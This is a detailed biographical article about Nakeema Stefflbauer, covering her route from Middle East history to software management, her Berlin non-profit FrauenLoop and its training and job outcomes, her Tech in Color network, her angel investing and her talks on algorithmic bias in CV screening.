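# Nakeema Stefflbauer: education, technology career and the founding of FrauenLoop in Berlin

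## From Middle East history to software management

Nakeema Stefflbauer is an American software executive in Berlin with a doctorate in history. She is best known as the founder of FrauenLoop, a Berlin non-profit that trains women for technology jobs. She already had a long career in software development when she founded it in 2016, according to the World Economic Forum's *This German non-profit is helping women break into the tech industry* (2021). She also started Tech in Color, a network for senior technology professionals in Europe from diverse ethnic and racial backgrounds, and invests in early-stage companies as an angel investor.

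Most of the public record of Stefflbauer's education and corporate work consists of short speaker profiles. Speakers usually supply these themselves, and hers share much of their wording, so agreement between them is weak confirmation. Many are undated, so several dates in her career are inferences, marked as such.

### Degrees and research

Stefflbauer comes from Brooklyn. She earned a BA at Brown University, then an MA and a PhD at Harvard, according to *Dr. Nakeema Stefflbauer*, her 2022 speaker page for EuroPython, a conference for users of the Python programming language. She studied modern Middle East history at Harvard, according to *Gender, race, and the German tech divide*, a podcast interview page from the business school ESMT Berlin. None of the profiles gives her subject at Brown, her dissertation title or the year of her doctorate.

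The Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin says on its podcast page *Purple Code with Nakeema Stefflbauer* that she spent years doing research in North Africa and the Middle East. It also calls her a decolonial researcher, a term for scholars who study how colonial rule still shapes institutions and ideas.

Stefflbauer drew on those years in a 2019 interview for Salaam Gateway's *FrauenLoop helps immigrant and refugee women get tech jobs in Germany*. Having lived in both regions, she said, she knew that women's enrolment in science and engineering was equal or nearly equal to men's at many Syrian, Egyptian, North African and Gulf universities, and much higher than at German ones. She gave no figures, but if she is right, a Berlin employer who assumes that a woman from Damascus has no technical schooling will often be wrong. She noticed this because she knew the region's universities, which is the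 clearest link in her interviews between her background as a historian and her work as a software manager.

### The move into technology

Stefflbauer probably moved into technology around 2000. The date is inferred from a slogan in the Gunda Werner Institute's *Dr. Nakeema Stefflbauer*, which introduces her as "in the tech trenches since Y2K" (the year 2000). It fits with *Nakeema Stefflbauer*, a September 2020 profile from the human rights organisation Humanity in Action, which mentions her "decades of digitalization experience". It is unclear whether she had finished her doctorate when she changed fields. Saying that she left academia may also be a little misleading, since no profile mentions a university post. re:publica's *Nakeema Stefflbauer*, a 2019 profile from a Berlin conference on digital society, calls her a career-changer, meaning someone who enters technology from another occupation,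 from academia or after a break from work.

Her reasons for the move are harder to establish. She discussed them with Tammi L. Coles, the host of the ESMT podcast, in an episode released in March 2021, but the article that ESMT Berlin published about the conversation that July covers other people's routes into the industry rather than hers. In it, she argues that the industry badly needs workers. She calls the idea that people must have a certain training or background "in order to even start" "deeply harmful" to both the industry and the economy. Her own move from history to software management gives her an obvious reason to believe this, but it is limited evidence because she arrived with degrees from two of the best-known universities in the United States, which most career-changers lack.

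Her first technology jobs were in New York, Toronto and Boston, according to the Weizenbaum Institute, which does not give their order or duration. *Meet The Woman Making German Tech More Inclusive* (Kpakima, 2023) also reports that she held many technology positions before Berlin. None of these sources names her employers, but re:publica's 2019 profile says she led digitalisation teams for Fortune 500 companies, the 500 largest American companies by revenue.

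### What she managed

Nearly every profile describes her work as digital transformation, which means moving an organisation's products, services or internal processes onto software. The profiles name no single project of hers, so the following example is only an illustration.

Suppose a motor insurer still handles claims on paper. After a collision, the driver telephones, receives a form and posts it back with photographs. A clerk types the details into the insurer's records, checks whether the policy covers the accident and passes the file to an assessor. The insurer now wants drivers to enter the details and upload the photographs from a phone. Software would then look up the policy and check the cover. Small, simple claims would go straight to payment, and the assessor would see only the rest.

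The phone app is the visible part of such a project and often the easy part. The new software has to read policy records that may be in a decades-old database. Somebody must decide which claims the software may settle without human review. The team has to test awkward cases, such as a driver with two policies or a car that changed hands the week before. The clerks need new work or new training, and the company will probably run the old and new processes side by side for some months in case the new one fails.

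A manager in charge of all this may write little or no code. The job is to decide what the team builds and in what order, get departments with different interests to agree, and answer for the result when customers start using it. *Nakeema Stefflbauer*, an entry in the Speakerinnen directory of women speakers, uses the phrase "software delivery expert" for roughly this role. EuroPython places her expertise in the early stages of conceiving, testing and developing a product.

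The Gunda Werner Institute lists five fields in which she led such projects:

- e-learning, or teaching through software
- e-commerce, or selling online
- financial technology ("fintech"), which includes software for payments and lending
- insurance technology ("insurtech"), the field of the example above
- enterprise resource planning (ERP), the business-management software in which a company keeps its accounts, purchasing, stock and staff records together

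An online shop has to win over customers who can leave, whereas ERP users are mostly employees who have to work with whatever their company has bought. Stefflbauer seems to have worked on both kinds of software. Speakerinnen credits her with products for business customers and consumers, and the Gunda Werner Institute with projects in the public and private sectors. EuroPython lists the same five fields and places the work in the United States, Canada and Germany. The profiles don't specify which fields correspond to which countries or how large the projects were, so they establish the breadth of her experience much better than its results.

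EuroPython also mentions her focus on "algorithmic explainability, equity, and fairness" alongside this experience. Explainability is the ability to give a person the reasons for a decision software makes. The insurance case shows why someone in her line of work might come to care about it. When software decides which claims to pay immediately, a driver whose claim is held back will want to know why, and the insurer will want to be sure that the rule does not disadvantage customers from certain districts or with certain names. People on the project choose that rule, often early and under time pressure.

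### Berlin and ERGO

Stefflbauer was working in Berlin by about 2014, a year inferred from an undated Projekt Zukunft interview, *Dr. Nakeema Stefflbauer, founder and CEO of FrauenLoop*. She said in it that she had spent about two years in the city's technology sector when she saw the need for FrauenLoop, which dates from 2016. She may have moved to Berlin somewhat before she began working there.

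She described the sector to Kpakima as "backward and barely up to speed with modern technology", and its lack of diversity took her aback. This is one newcomer's judgement, and she gave it years later as the head of an organisation that aims to change the sector. But she had worked in three North American cities by then and had something to compare it with.

Her employers in those first Berlin years are as little known as her North American ones. The 2019 re:publica profile mentions work for Fortune 500 companies in Berlin as well, but names none of them. It also calls her a "recent executive MBA recipient", which dates the degree to 2019 or shortly before (inferred). The degree, from the Quantic School of Business and Technology, is a management qualification for experienced professionals, who usually keep working while they study. If the date is right, she probably studied for it while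 FrauenLoop was already running and after well over a decade in the industry, so it can't have been her way into management.

The only employer the profiles name is the insurer ERGO. A separate, undated profile from re:publica lists her as Division Director at ERGO Technology & Services S.A., the insurer's technology company, where she managed the Digital Client Services portfolio. The podcast Women Authors of Achievement gives her title as Director of Digital Client Services at ERGO. The two titles most likely describe the same job.

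Neither text dates the appointment, and an end date is also missing. The podcast episode came out before June 2024 (inferred) and presents the post as her current one. The dated profiles from 2019, 2020 and 2022 don't mention ERGO, which would fit a start in 2022 or later. This is weak evidence, because speakers often omit an employer when they appear in another capacity, and EuroPython listed only FrauenLoop as her affiliation in 2022.

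According to both ERGO profiles, she had more than 15 years of experience leading corporate digital transformations in the United States and Europe. The date of the podcast episode implies that she was leading such projects by about 2009, long before she came to Berlin's technology sector. Both profiles also list her as chief executive of FrauenLoop, so she was running the non-profit while holding a corporate job at ERGO.

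## FrauenLoop: origins, teaching and results

### Two accounts of the founding

Stefflbauer has given two explanations for why she started FrauenLoop, whose name is German for "women's loop". In her Projekt Zukunft interview, she said that every working day she left her own Berlin neighbourhood for "a bubble in tech", where people were mostly male, mostly white and mostly under 35. After about two years of this contrast, she wanted to bring the two worlds together. Age mattered to her as well as sex and origin because, she pointed out, everyone will be over 35 one day.

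Kpakima's article gives an angrier account, involving a training effort for refugees that the article does not name. Stefflbauer said the effort's leaders didn't care about the lack of women as long as they had "refugees to stand in the front of their photos". So she went to refugee hostels herself, found women who wanted to learn technical skills and set up an organisation to train them.

These two stories fit together fairly well. The first explains what she thought was wrong with the industry, and the second explains why she started her own project instead of joining an existing one. The timing fits too. Germany had taken in more than half a million refugees in 2015. Two years later, most still had no job and start-ups were trying to train some of them, according to *In Germany, Tech Leaders Teach Refugees How To Code* (Kakissis, 2017), a report for the American broadcaster NPR. Neither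 account gives the order of the two experiences.

The first classes suggest that both motives mattered from the start. Stefflbauer told Salaam Gateway that half the students in the first year were Syrian and half were German. Visits to hostels could explain at most the Syrian half. The same profile gives a reason that applies to both groups: she had seen that women needed the right contacts or impressive academic credentials to get into technology, while men got in fairly easily with or without a computer science background.

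### Legal form

By 2019 FrauenLoop was a gUG, according to re:publica's profile of Stefflbauer that year. A gUG is a German limited company with low starting capital and recognised non-profit status. A founder can set one up with a single euro, whereas an ordinary German limited company needs €25,000. Non-profit status brings tax advantages, but the owners may not pay themselves the profits.

*FrauenLoop gUG (haftungsbeschränkt)*, an entry from the company-data service Implisense, puts FrauenLoop in the service's smallest size class and lists its registered purpose as teaching programming and online communication to women, regardless of migration background or previous knowledge. The purpose also includes teaching programming to children through play. Descriptions of the classes mention only adults, so teaching children may never have become a large part of the work. Founders have good reason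 to define a non-profit's purpose broadly, because German non-profits may spend their money only on the purposes in their articles.

FrauenLoop's *Become a Coding Mentor for Women* (2019), a notice for volunteers, describes the organisation as both a German non-profit and a registered 501(c)(3) corporation in the United States. Section 501(c)(3) of the American tax code exempts charities from federal income tax. American donors can usually deduct gifts to such charities from their taxable income, which is useful to a founder who previously worked in New York and Boston.

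### Who takes part

When Kakissis visited a class in 2017, young women sat around a long table designing websites. One had managed an office in Yemen. Another, from Syria, hoped a technology salary would one day pay for a filmmaking career. Stefflbauer, who had appealed to the women's professional ambitions, told Kakissis that those she attracted were relieved to find "something that's not cooking or sewing" and that they spoke of their university degrees.

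This made the students an unusual group. Kakissis cites an estimate by the Institute for Employment Research, a German research body, that only about a quarter of Syrians in Germany had a college degree and fewer than half had a high-school diploma. FrauenLoop seems to have drawn on better-educated refugees, at least in its early years, which affects how much its job figures can show.

In FrauenLoop's first year, each teaching cycle had 10 to 15 women. Yemeni, Iranian, Palestinian, Hungarian, Romanian and Egyptian women joined later. By 2019 a cycle had 30 to 35 women, about 80% of them immigrants or refugees and 20% German nationals. More than a hundred women had studied with FrauenLoop by then.

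Stefflbauer told Projekt Zukunft that the student body had "on average over 20 nationalities", a figure that describes the women studying at any one time. Kpakima reported a higher figure of nearly 40 countries, which covers all the women who had enrolled from the launch to early 2023.

FrauenLoop's own notice is addressed to career-changers, immigrants and parents, including women from Germany. Sarah Chander, then a senior policy adviser at the campaign network European Digital Rights, by contrast emphasised race and marginalisation. She told Kpakima that FrauenLoop was one of the few technology inclusion initiatives centred on "racialized and marginalized women", and called this vital because technology companies had excluded and harmed women of colour. Chander works on digital rights and knows the field, so her view of FrauenLoop's place in it carries some weight, but her comments are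 about whom the organisation serves and are not evidence of how well the teaching works.

"One of the few" may also describe the earlier years better than the present. Projekt Zukunft's *Berlin* (2025), the city government's inventory of women's initiatives in the digital, media and creative industries, lists about 190. About 45 of these had appeared since 2021, and many of the new ones are for international women, women with a migration background or women of colour.

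### From application to job interview

Women may hear about FrauenLoop from a former student or, like the Egyptian participant Haidy Ahmed, through a Facebook post. FrauenLoop "selects and trains" its participants (ESMT Berlin podcast note, 2021) and, according to the city's inventory, forms three training groups a year through an application process. Neither source gives the selection criteria or the number of applicants it rejects. Applicants need no experience in technology, but they need English, the language of all the courses.

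The training takes about a year. In 2017 a course lasted 12 weeks. In 2019 Stefflbauer told Salaam Gateway that a woman with no technical background needed three cycles of classes, plus three or four weekend workshops, to reach a junior job, though some women needed less time and others slightly more. The 12-month evening course that the World Economic Forum described in 2021 is most likely the same sequence, presented as a single course. If a cycle still lasted 12 weeks, three would take 36 weeks, leaving time for breaks, practice and job applications.

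The classes are in the evening to fit around women's other commitments, but a year of evening study can still be hard for someone with a small child. Ahmed, for example, switched from front-end development (building the part of a website that visitors see) to software testing, partly because her young daughter left her little time to study and she found testing easier to learn. She also says she fell in love with testing.

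By 2019 students could choose between three tracks. The subjects have varied over the years. FrauenLoop's notice lists web development, data analytics, software quality assurance and machine learning, and a 2020 episode note from the podcast *Speak Like a CEO* adds network security.

At an online shoe shop, for example, a front-end developer builds the page where customers pick a size, using HTML for the content, CSS for the appearance and JavaScript for what happens after a click. A data analyst uses SQL, a language for querying databases, to retrieve last month's orders, and then Python or the charting program Power BI to find out which shoes customers send back. In quality assurance, the field Ahmed took up, a tester tries things like ordering minus one pair of shoes or pressing the payment button twice, to find faults before customers do. With machine learning, the shop could train a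 program on past orders to predict which sizes it will need next month. FrauenLoop also teaches Git, a tool that records every change to a program's code so that several people can work on it without overwriting one another's changes.

The teachers are volunteer mentors who work in the industry. The notice asks for advanced programming knowledge and current experience in technology, and FrauenLoop tries to find mentors whose backgrounds resemble those of the students. Haneen Abdallah, a software engineer from Damascus who had reached Germany on a student visa, was teaching there in 2017 while working as an Android app developer. She told Kakissis what she could offer besides technical knowledge: "I'm refugee here, and I already got job." Her example could show students who had never met a Syrian woman with a programming job in Berlin that such a career was possible. Not everyone was convinced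 at first; Abdallah said the students kept telling her that she was lucky and more advanced than they were.

The weekend workshops deal with getting hired. Students learn to pass employers' coding tests and to present themselves to employers, with particular attention to CVs. A standard German CV gives the applicant's age, nationality and marital status, which people in many other countries leave out. Stefflbauer believes these details can count against a woman before anyone has read her application.

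Gelavizh Ahmadi, who took part in 2018, had a doctorate in physics from the Free University of Berlin, but her applications for computing jobs rarely got past the first screening. She received more replies after she removed her Iranian nationality from her CV. This is only one woman's experience, and other parts of her applications may also have changed, but it shows why a programming school would spend weekends working on CVs.

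Sara Alkilani fled Syria for Germany in 2015 and joined FrauenLoop in 2020, after reading that AI automation would make many jobs redundant. Having already started again once, she felt "very insecure" about losing her next job to a machine and decided to move into the industry that was building such machines. By June 2021 she was working as a data analyst. She credited the course with the skills that got her the job, and told the World Economic Forum that the other women had helped her whenever she was confused, without expecting anything in return.

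### Costs and labels

In 2021 FrauenLoop subsidised the course for refugees and asylum seekers and asked other participants for a donation. The amount is not public, nor is who funded the subsidy. Volunteer teaching presumably keeps costs down. Companies have helped in other ways. In 2017, for example, five students were expected to get paid six-month internships at Deutsche Telekom.

FrauenLoop refuses to call the programme a "bootcamp", the usual name for a short, intensive programming course. In its notice, it treats the word as a buzzword and says that its evening classes and weekend workshops fill gaps that most intensive programmes leave. This schedule matters to women who have a day job or a German class in the morning, because they can't attend a full-time course. Some organisations, however, also use "bootcamp" for part-time courses.

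In the notice, the organisation also rejects the word "charity" because, it says, the women establishing or re-establishing themselves professionally make the main effort. This is legally odd for a 501(c)(3) organisation, but it makes more sense as a description of the work. The students spend a year of evenings training, and Stefflbauer had already objected to people who used refugees for publicity.

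### What the job figures measure

Stefflbauer told the World Economic Forum in 2021 that about 40% of FrauenLoop's graduates had found work. In February 2023 Kpakima reported that about 50 women complete the programme in an average year and that 10 to 15 of them (20% to 30%) receive offers of full-time technology jobs.

The two figures probably count different things, so the drop may not mean that results got worse. The 2021 figure seems to cover all graduates since 2016 and any job they had found by 2021. Ahmadi trained in 2018 and had only "recently" started as an AI developer for the car industry when the 2021 article appeared. She belongs in the 40%, but a count of offers made to women finishing in 2018 might well have missed her.

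"Employment" is also a broader term than "full-time roles in the tech space", since it can include part-time work and perhaps jobs outside technology. Forty percent of 50 graduates is 20 women. If 5 to 10 of them worked part-time, worked in another industry or found their jobs later, both figures could be true of the same group. The share in work could also have fallen. Stefflbauer said in 2021 that it was growing, but the 2023 figure does not show growth.

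Both figures exclude women who dropped out. Nobody has published the number who enrol each year, so the completion rate is unknown. The 2023 figure suggests that the programme had grown. If 50 women finish each year and each attends three cycles, a cycle must have at least 50 students on average, compared with 30 to 35 in 2019.

Comparing FrauenLoop with other schools is difficult for similar reasons. More than half the graduates of the ReDI School, another Berlin non-profit that teaches technology to refugees, have found permanent jobs, mostly in IT, according to Ashoka's *Building Bridges Through IT*. But ReDI had 8,011 participants in 2023, across several cities and in Denmark, and the jobs figure has no stated time limit. Judging which school does better would require the same definition of a job, the same deadline and similar students.

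Even if counted more accurately, neither FrauenLoop figure would show how many of the women would have found technology jobs without the course. Suppose that 15 of 50 graduates get such a job, giving a published rate of 30%. If 10 of 50 equally able and determined women who never attended would also get one, the course made the difference for about five graduates. If only one of those 50 women would, it made the difference for about 14.

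FrauenLoop's effect on its students' careers is hard to isolate because it selects them for motivation, many arrive with degrees, and some are also doing other things that help. Reem Alnajjar, who had managed projects for the UN refugee agency in Damascus, attended a CV workshop and joined the data programme and job coaching. She then did a paid internship at Deutsche Telekom and a master's degree at the Free University, and by 2019 had signed a contract for full-time work on a data fraud project. FrauenLoop very likely helped her, but the degree and the internship presumably did too.

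Researchers can measure a course's effect when it has more applicants than places. They assign the places by lottery and later compare the women who got one with those who did not. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be about equally motivated and qualified at the start. *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women* (Athey and Palikot, 2022) evaluates two programmes in Poland this way. One used mentoring to widen women's professional networks. The other, called Challenges, helped them produce credible evidence of their skills. After twelve months, mentoring had raised the share of women working in technology by 15 percentage points and Challenges by 11.

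These results are encouraging for FrauenLoop, which also offers mentors and practical training, but they do not estimate its effect, because the courses, the students and the labour market were all different. Nor does FrauenLoop's 20% to 30% show that it does better than the Polish programmes, because it includes women who would have succeeded anyway, whom Athey and Palikot's 15 points exclude.

The method can work for a course much like FrauenLoop's. In *Coding Bootcamps for Female Digital Employment*, a World Bank study, Aramburu, Goicoechea and Mobarak offered a random subset of female applicants in Buenos Aires and Bogotá places on a part-time programming course, with scholarships for most of the fees. The researchers collected follow-up data shortly after the course ended, so the study measures short-term effects and would miss somebody who, like Ahmadi, found the right job years later.

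FrauenLoop could in principle measure its effect by drawing lots among qualified applicants, but its small size would make the result uncertain. Suppose 25% of 50 women with places found technology jobs, compared with 10% of 50 women without. The difference would be 15 points, as large as the effect of mentoring in Poland, but the margin of error would also be about 15 points in either direction. To get a clear answer, FrauenLoop would have to combine several years of applicants and turn away suitable women by lot. A small organisation that relies on volunteers may reasonably decide that it has better uses for its time.

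### FrauenLoop in 2026

The latest dated evidence of FrauenLoop's work is the city's inventory, which lists it among the initiatives active in January 2025. About 25 others had closed since 2021 because of the pandemic and economic trouble, including Berlin Geekettes and Women Who Code, two of the city's pioneers. To qualify, an initiative needed an active online presence and current offers. Because Projekt Zukunft relied on what its researchers could find online, the entry is better evidence that FrauenLoop was advertising courses than that it was filling them.

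The volunteer notice, last updated on 8 October 2025, lists Stefflbauer as the contact. She therefore probably still holds the title of founder and chief executive in 2026, as given in re:publica's undated profile, but no source from 2026 confirms this.

The notice also says that FrauenLoop is "currently" teaching remotely. That may still be true, but the notice dates from October 2019 and the sentence could be left over from the pandemic. Remote classes would open the programme to women outside Berlin but make it harder to recreate the long table that Kakissis saw in 2017.

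FrauenLoop's present funding is unclear. Stefflbauer mentioned "corporate tech partners" to Projekt Zukunft, but she was talking about reducing bias in recruitment and did not say whether they gave money. The most recent public description of what participants pay is from 2021, when the arrangement involved subsidies and donations. The most recent figures on jobs are Kpakima's, from February 2023.

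## Networks, investing and public speaking

### Tech in Color

Stefflbauer's other organisation, Tech in Color, is for people who already have senior jobs in technology, while FrauenLoop prepares women for their first. ESMT Berlin says Tech in Color aims to give people from diverse ethnic backgrounds more "visibility and opportunities". Unlike FrauenLoop, it doesn't seem to be only for women.

A woman who has run an engineering department for ten years is more likely to need contacts than an evening course in SQL, because companies often fill jobs at her level through people they already know. A company looking for a technical director asks its board members and investors for names, and hers doesn't come up. A network can get her name mentioned to them, or get her a speaking slot at a conference where such people meet. FrauenLoop's mentors also provide contacts, but its students have to learn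 the work first.

Such professionals may be isolated, although figures on ethnicity in European technology are scarce. The World Economic Forum article on FrauenLoop cites a 2019 survey by the investment firm Atomico of 1,200 European technology founders, of whom 84% identified as white and less than 1% as Black, African or Caribbean. The survey covered founders rather than senior employees, so it is only a rough guide to the people Tech in Color is for.

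In the same article, Stefflbauer argued that senior staff matter to newcomers, asking why anyone would join a company that had never hired a person who wasn't white, given "all the unpaid, stressful work to educate others" that would follow. If she is right, a company with some senior people of colour will find it easier to attract FrauenLoop's graduates, and probably to keep them.

She had founded Tech in Color by 2 March 2021, when ESMT Berlin released its podcast episode with her. Humanity in Action mentioned FrauenLoop but not Tech in Color in its September 2020 profile, so she may have started the network in the six months between. None of her profiles gives the network's number of members or describes a specific event.

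### Included VC and Atomico

Stefflbauer has also worked in start-up investing. Venture capital firms raise money from large investors and buy shares in start-ups, expecting many to fail and a few to grow enough to cover the losses. She writes and speaks about bias in venture capital and AI, according to an undated profile from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation close to the Green party. The profile doesn't give her argument, but a common complaint is that investors hear about start-ups through friends and former colleagues, so founders outside those circles never get a meeting.

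Knowledge4Innovation calls Stefflbauer a Venture Fellow at Included VC, a fellowship for aspiring investors from underrepresented backgrounds. Its undated profile gives no joining date, but she can't have joined before 2019, when the fellowship began, according to Leland's commercial guide *The 10 Best Venture Capital Fellowships (2026)*. The guide describes the current programme, which runs remotely for about six months and charges fellows only an application fee. The programme may have been different when Stefflbauer attended.

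The London firm Atomico announced eight new members of its angel programme on 14 April 2022, and Sifted's *VC firm Atomico launches fourth angel programme* (2022) lists Stefflbauer among them. Atomico's own announcement (2022) confirms the date and the number but does not name the eight. Sifted interviewed the head of the programme for its article, so its list very probably came from the firm.

Angel investors normally risk their own money, but Atomico gives each new angel $100,000 of the firm's money to invest in companies they choose. It rules out a few fields, such as firearms, tobacco and pornography, but no committee checks whether a choice suits the firm's strategy. The angels invest very early, often as a company's first backers, while Atomico normally waits until a later funding round. Atomico does not promise further funding to the companies its angels back.

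The angels also receive a share of any profit, called "carry". Suppose an angel puts $20,000 into a start-up and the stake later sells for $220,000. At 20%, a common rate in venture capital, the carry would be $40,000 of the $200,000 profit. Most of that might go to the angel who found the company and the rest to a pool that all the angels share. Atomico doesn't publish the percentages, but it says it set up the pool so that angels would help one another. If the start-up fails, Atomico bears the loss, so people who aren't already rich can become angel investors.

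In 2021, the year before, 18 new angels made 81 investments, with an average cheque of $20,000. Half of the programme's investments that year, including those by returning angels, went to teams with at least one female founder, and 34% to teams with at least one founder of colour. Sifted reported that for 2022 the firm wanted at least half of its angels to be women and at least half to be non-white. The firm seems to expect people with different contacts to find different founders, which would make the head of FrauenLoop an obvious choice.

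None of Stefflbauer's profiles names a company she backed, so it is unknown whether her own investments followed this pattern. EuroPython said in 2022 that she invested both privately and through Atomico, so she has also invested some of her own money. re:publica's later, undated profile calls her an "active angel investor for Atomico" who backs software companies in Europe, including AI companies. A first term in the programme lasts 12 months, and some investors are invited to continue. If the profile dates from after April 2023, Atomico probably invited her back, though speakers sometimes keep an old affiliation in their biographies.

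### Talks on automated discrimination

Most of Stefflbauer's talks are about how software affects people its makers did not have in mind. According to her entry in the Speakerinnen directory, her subject is "Algorithmic Impact" and she does not speak for free, even for charitable purposes. This is consistent with her complaint about educating others without pay.

By September 2020 she had spoken on automated decisions and discrimination at the 2019 re:publica conference in Berlin, at the Heinrich Böll Foundation and at the European Parliament, according to Humanity in Action. She also gave a keynote at the organisation's Action Academy in Amsterdam, according to *Dr. Nakeema Damali Stefflbauer*, a Silbersalz Festival profile from about 2021. The exact dates of the Böll and Amsterdam talks are not public.

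Stefflbauer's European Parliament appearance has the fullest record. *Automated Discrimination?* (2019) is the programme of a hearing that Greens/EFA, the Parliament's group of Green and regionalist parties, organised in Brussels on 12 December 2019. Stefflbauer sat on the first of two panels, about how bias gets into automated decisions by public authorities and companies. The other speakers were the human rights lawyer Christiaan van Veen, the computer scientists Seda Gürses and Florian Gallwitz, and the journalist Sanne Blauw. An official from the European Commission's department for digital policy responded. The Silbersalz Festival calls her contribution a keynote, but it was probably short, since there were five speakers in 75 minutes.

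It is less clear whether she took part in a second event at the Parliament. When Projekt Zukunft asked about FrauenLoop's biggest success, she said it was probably an invitation to present the organisation on "a European parliamentary panel" as a best practice. She may have meant the December 2019 hearing, where the programme introduced her as FrauenLoop's founder and described its training. But her answer was about including more adults, whereas the hearing was about biased software and its organisers left solutions to the second panel, so two events seem slightly more likely than one. Only the hearing is certain, because the interview is undated and she mentioned only an invitation.

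Three months later she gave a talk, "Future Tense: AI From the Margins", with Nushin Yazdani, a designer, artist and AI researcher who works on technology and social justice. The talk was part of a digital feminism festival at the Berlin theatre Hebbel am Ufer, but the pandemic closed the venue that month. The festival programme, dgtl fmnsm's *HOT MESS* (2020), shows that the organisers moved the talk to the theatre's YouTube channel, at 18:30 on 27 March 2020.

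Hebbel am Ufer's announcement, *Nakeema Stefflbauer B2B Nushin Yazdani* (2020), asks what it is like to live in "a world that was designed without you" and to dodge tools that exclude or misclassify people. It then argues that the norms AI creates keep an unfair system going. "B2B" presumably stands for "back to back", DJ slang for two people sharing a set. According to the Silbersalz Festival, a video talk by the two women with the same title was on show at the Detroit Science Academy in autumn 2021. The video may be a recording of the Berlin talk or a later version, but the work dates back to 2020.

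On 24 September 2021 Stefflbauer gave an online lecture for Futuress, a feminist platform for design and politics. Futuress' announcement, *Outing and Outsmarting Discriminating Algorithms* (2021), lists office doors that open when someone smiles, personality tests by video and software that grades how trustworthy a voice sounds. It contrasts these with the popular picture of AI as talking computers or robots that take jobs. It suggests that people who know AI mainly from television can easily miss the automated decisions already affecting their healthcare, education and job searches.

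The lecture also covered the practical question of whether people could avoid a computer's categories by hiding or revealing parts of themselves. This can work for a job applicant, who chooses what to put in a CV, but it is much harder for someone classified by voice or face.

Futuress describes Stefflbauer's early research more fully than other hosts do. She studied migration, informal labour and black-market trade in North Africa and the Middle East. People in such work often leave few official records, so the research may have prepared her to ask how computers handle people who don't fit their categories. She hasn't made that connection in any of her published interviews.

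According to the same page, Female One Zero named her in "Changemakers: 10 Women Who Make A Difference". Several hosts say she writes about technology and marginalised groups, but name no essays. Her Speakerinnen entry links to a personal website and FrauenLoop's blog, where some of this writing may have appeared. Her interviews are the best source for her views in detail.

### Her argument about CV screening

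In 2021, Stefflbauer explained one of these automated decisions, CV screening, at some length to the World Economic Forum. The screening software ranks or rejects job applications before a person reads them.

Suppose a company has hired 100 programmers over the years, nearly all of them men who studied in Germany. It gives a program the CVs of everyone who ever applied, marked to show who was hired, and the program looks for details that separate the two groups. None of the people hired took maternity leave, so the program counts maternity leave against an applicant, even though nobody programmed it to and the leave has nothing to do with writing code. A degree from a foreign university can count against an applicant in the same way.

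When the next woman with such a CV applies, the program gives her a low score or rejects her. She is then not among the candidates "even being seen by humans", as Stefflbauer put it, and she doesn't find out why. She may keep "applying and applying" with the same CV, and companies with similar software may keep turning her down.

Stefflbauer also said that some software looks for particular words, so an applicant who doesn't know this may use too few of the right ones or include a possible "trigger word" such as "married". Such a filter doesn't need to learn from past hires, because a recruiter can write the list of words by hand.

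Her account of the learning software, in which no successful applicant had taken maternity leave, is incomplete. The software would learn a bias against leave if the company had also rejected women who mentioned it, or if the software simply favoured applicants who resemble past hires. Both are quite plausible in a company that has mostly hired men. But a program that compares successful and unsuccessful applicants could not learn to penalise leave if neither group mentioned it.

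Amazon developed a recruitment program using data from a mostly male workforce, and the program marked down CVs that suggested the applicant was a woman. This supports Stefflbauer's point about sex, but it doesn't show how many employers in Germany used such software in 2021 or how their programs treated foreign schools, and the article reports no test of either.

Her argument also fits some software better than others. An employer may now ask a general-purpose language model to rate CVs without training it on the company's past decisions. Such a model can still be biased, but the bias would come from the text and feedback its developers used to train it, and an all-male programming team alone would not explain it.

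FrauenLoop's CV workshops help women get past the filters, which is slightly at odds with Stefflbauer's long-term goal. She told Projekt Zukunft that she would love to see an industry in which mothers, people of colour and visibly religious people don't have to change themselves to fit in. A woman who deletes "married" from her CV is making a small change of this kind, but she needs a job now and can't wait for every employer to fix its software. For the longer term, Stefflbauer proposes involving women and ethnic minorities in creating and testing the software. Otherwise, she said, "we're either going to be ignored, or we may even be harmed by it".

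The article's main example is Gelavizh Ahmadi, the physicist who got more replies after she removed her Iranian nationality from her CV. She suspected racial bias, "algorithmic or not", because she was overqualified for some of the jobs and exactly qualified for others.

Ahmadi was right to leave both possibilities open. A program that had learned to mark down Iranian applicants would have rejected her first CV and accepted the second, but so would a prejudiced recruiter. Somebody may also have seen "Iranian" and assumed that she needed a work permit, although she also had German citizenship. That would still be unfair to her, but a clearer line about citizenship might have fixed it. She saw only the replies, so she could not tell which of these had happened.

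Separating the software's effect from the recruiters' would take a controlled test. A researcher could run two copies of her CV, identical except for nationality, through the screening software and compare the scores. The researcher could then show each recruiter one of the two versions, without any score, and compare their decisions. A gap at either stage would suggest that nationality affected the result there. Gaps could well appear at both stages in the same company, since the software may have learned from those recruiters' earlier choices.
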